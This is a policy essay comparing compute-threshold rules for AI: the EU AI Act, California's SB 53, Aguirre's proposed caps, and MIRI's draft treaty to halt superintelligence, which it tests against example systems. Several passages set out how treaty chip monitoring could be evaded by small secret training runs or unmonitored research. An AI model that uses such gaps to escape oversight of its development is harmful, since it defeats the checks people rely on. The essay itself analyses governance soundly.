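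"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written description. The guidelines also give examples of specialised models that fall outside the definition, such as those that only play chess or forecast the weather. A model that only transcribes speech also falls outside it, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it does a narrow set of tasks.

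The Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The stricter duties never apply to a specialised model, however much computing power it used.

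The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and did not change the definition of a general-purpose model.

### Training compute in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

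New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out its law will matter well beyond the state. In November 2026 California released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

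A compute threshold is more practical than a test of ability because a company can calculate before training starts how much compute it will use, and outsiders can estimate the amount from the number of chips and the electricity they use. But the amount of compute doesn't measure what the model can do.

Under SB 53, a frontier model must also be designed for general use. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because of the danger that a fairly small genome model could help someone design a pathogen.

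President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per letter, so this version took about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is about 20 times the order's limit for biological models but a fiftieth of its general limit.

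### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Autonomy means acting without supervision, generality means handling a broad range of tasks, and intelligence means skill at them. Aguirre proposes a rule against building systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans.

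Systems that lack at least one of the three could continue as "Tool AI", which need not be narrow. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the same essay, lists AlphaFold as narrow AI but describes Tool AI as a mixture of narrow systems and general-purpose models under guaranteed control. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

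Autonomy, generality and intelligence are matters of degree, so the proposal adds measures that are easier to enforce. Governments would cap computation at 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Developers would be liable for any harm done by a system that combined all three properties, even if they had not been negligent. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability, giving them a financial reason to leave out at least one property.

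Autonomy is a weak place to draw the line because it depends partly on the software around a model. A chatbot that waits for a person after every answer has little autonomy, but the same model can work alone for hours once a developer gives it tools and a long task. In early 2025 Aguirre could describe general systems as needing constant human oversight, but that is much less true of the models of late 2026. A regulator would therefore have to inspect how companies use a model as well as the model itself.

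### A ban on superintelligence and a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed within weeks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody can test a system for that ability before building it, and by then the ban would have failed.

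Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, tried to turn this aim into enforceable rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains their draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt would begin before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

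The limits on training have three levels:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody could train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the work.
- Below 10^22, anyone could train a model freely.

People could keep using existing models. The governing body could also allow larger training runs in fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

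A limit on computing power alone is not enough, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues want to keep this ban narrow, and they compare it with existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

#### How inspectors would check

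Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies make. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would check in person that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

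The limit of 16 chips looks well chosen for large training runs. If each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22 in 18 days, so somebody could secretly do work that was supposed to be monitored.

Research would be much harder to check. The AI agents in PostTrainBench improved small models in ten hours on a single H100, which can perform at most about 4 × 10^19 operations in that time. That is less than half a per cent of the monitoring threshold. Inspectors who watched only large groups of chips would never notice such an experiment.

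Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist and that the treaty would give up the American lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries would need worldwide enforcement, because someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Three systems under four rules

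AlphaFold 2, a general chatbot and an automated AI researcher show how differently these rules work. Training AlphaFold 2 took 11 days and at most about 7 × 10^21 operations, assuming each of the 128 processor cores could do roughly 6 × 10^13 per second.

Suppose the chatbot took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Its owner then trains a copy in AI research for another 3 × 10^25 operations and uses that copy only inside the company.

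| Rule | AlphaFold 2 | Chatbot | In-house AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt | Covered, with the stricter duties | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Aguirre's proposal | Allowed | Allowed under close human control | Depends on its breadth |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Allowed | Existing model allowed, new one banned | Banned |

None of the four rules covers AlphaFold 2, which seems right. Evo 2 is a harder case. It falls outside European law because DNA is not language, and outside California's law because it is specialised, but a new model of the same size would need a special exception under the draft treaty.

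The European rule is weakest for a model that does AI research. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts those used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that designing the next commercial model is essential to a product, but the company would dispute this, and the model might finish its work before a court ruled.

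SB 53 handles internal use better, since large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in that use. But in this example the law covers the AI researcher only because the extra training brought the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If training the original chatbot had taken 6 × 10^25 operations, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 and the law would not apply, even if the AI researcher were just as good.

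Under Aguirre's proposal, an AI system that does AI research with high autonomy and intelligence could count as a tool if it knew only about AI. Yet Aguirre expects a runaway increase in capability once AI matches human AI researchers. The three-property test would therefore not cover the specialised system most likely to lead to the outcome he wants to prevent. The cap on computing power would not stop it either, since 1.1 × 10^26 is far below the limit of 10^27.

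The draft treaty would ban the AI system that does AI research, both because training it would exceed the treaty's limit on training and because its work would be banned research. The drawback is that the treaty also bans new versions of an ordinary chatbot. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

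### Anthropic's figures

Until December 2026, developers kept secret how much computing power the leading models took to train, so outsiders had to guess. On 4 December, alongside *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that these figures include training after the initial stage, so they are comparable with California's threshold.

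California's law therefore does not treat most of those models as frontier models, even though one of the world's leading AI companies made them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. The law may still cover Anthropic's strongest models. A reply to backslashN points out that if only "most" models are below the threshold, the largest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could be above it.

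McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. If they fall to a sixth each year, each tenfold drop takes about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year, and automated AI research would speed up the algorithmic improvement.

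The thresholds also correspond to very different budgets. The budget estimates assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. They leave out salaries and failed experiments.

| Operations | Where the figure appears | Approximate cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring under the draft treaty | $14,000 |
| 10^23 | EU test for general-purpose models; 2023 limit for biological models | $140,000 |
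| 10^24 | Ban under the draft treaty | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | $14 million |
| 10^26 | SB 53; general limit in the 2023 order | $140 million |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's cap | $1.4 billion |

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the same as the EU's. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. In October the investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that a limit of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A start-up could raise $14 million, but lawmakers can protect small companies with a revenue test like California's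 and still have a low threshold for large ones.

backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for treaties. If leading models need less computing power than people thought, a rival could train one on chips that nobody is monitoring, which is a serious problem for plans that would monitor only the largest data centres. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower than California's, so it would still have stopped any Claude model that took more than 10^24 operations. Better algorithms could eventually make that limit ineffective too, so the treaty depends heavily on its ban on research, which is the hardest part to check.

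Companies have also considered limits based on what a model has learned. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each laboratory would pause once its model's loss fell to an agreed level, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit.

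Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write programs and solve scientific problems through trial and error. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do AI research. Loss on ordinary text also does not measure the abilities of a model trained on proteins or sonar recordings. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms in the first stage of training, which a compute limit cannot do, but it would work best alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities.

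### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order defines Super Intelligence by referring to the existing legal definition of AI (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026), and it does not say that existing systems are smarter than people.

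That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including AlphaFold, a chess program and an email filter. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now, so the order does not change which systems any law covers.

This may be temporary. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a law defining the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If Congress adopted the present definition under the new name, American law would use "superintelligence" for almost everything that researchers call AI, including email filters. A treaty that banned "superintelligence" would then need its own, narrower definition.

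*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still used "AI" after the change. Trump defended the new name by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super".

On the day of the order, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

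The Accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it does not have to define a dangerous system. Such a commitment could in principle cover an AI system that does research in-house, whether or not it was general and however many operations its training took. But the Accord does not bind companies that have not signed it, and signatories can withdraw. A company that expected a decisive advantage from breaking its promise would have the strongest reason to do so.

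### Should specialised AI be exempt?

Most specialised systems are useful and pose little danger. Regulators have limited staff, and inspecting weather models leaves them less time for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Specialised systems are also easier to test because engineers know what they are supposed to do, whereas testing a general model means searching for dangerous abilities that nobody intended.

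An exemption for specialised AI could also make a halt to AGI development more acceptable. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country holds back only if steady development earns it enough. A treaty that lets countries keep improving medical and industrial AI increases that income and so reduces the incentive to race.

But breadth is a poor measure of danger. A genome-design model could help someone start an epidemic, and a system that found submarines could frighten a nuclear power into firing first. Companies could also exploit an exemption. A developer could divide the work among services like Drexler's, training separate models to write code, design experiments, analyse results and check for errors, each with 8 × 10^25 operations. Training all four would take 3.2 × 10^26 operations, but none would cross California's threshold, and a lawyer could describe each as specialised.

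Measures outside AI law can also control these dangers. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover submarine-finding software even if its definition were broader. The limits on weapons near mobile missiles that Geist and Lohn suggested would deal with that threat more directly. Governments can likewise require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model was used to design them.

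AI that does AI research has no such outside control, because it produces software that its owner can use immediately. An exemption for specialised AI is therefore a reasonable default, but it should not cover systems that do AI research. Biological models need a lower threshold, as they had in the 2023 order. Regulators should also add up the computing power of models that a company trains to work together.

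Rival states would need to check each other's use of even a well-written exemption. If China asked to train a very large medical model under the draft treaty, American inspectors would want to see the training data and code to be sure the model was not learning to do AI research or design pathogens. China would have good commercial and military reasons to refuse, and the United States would probably refuse a similar request from China.
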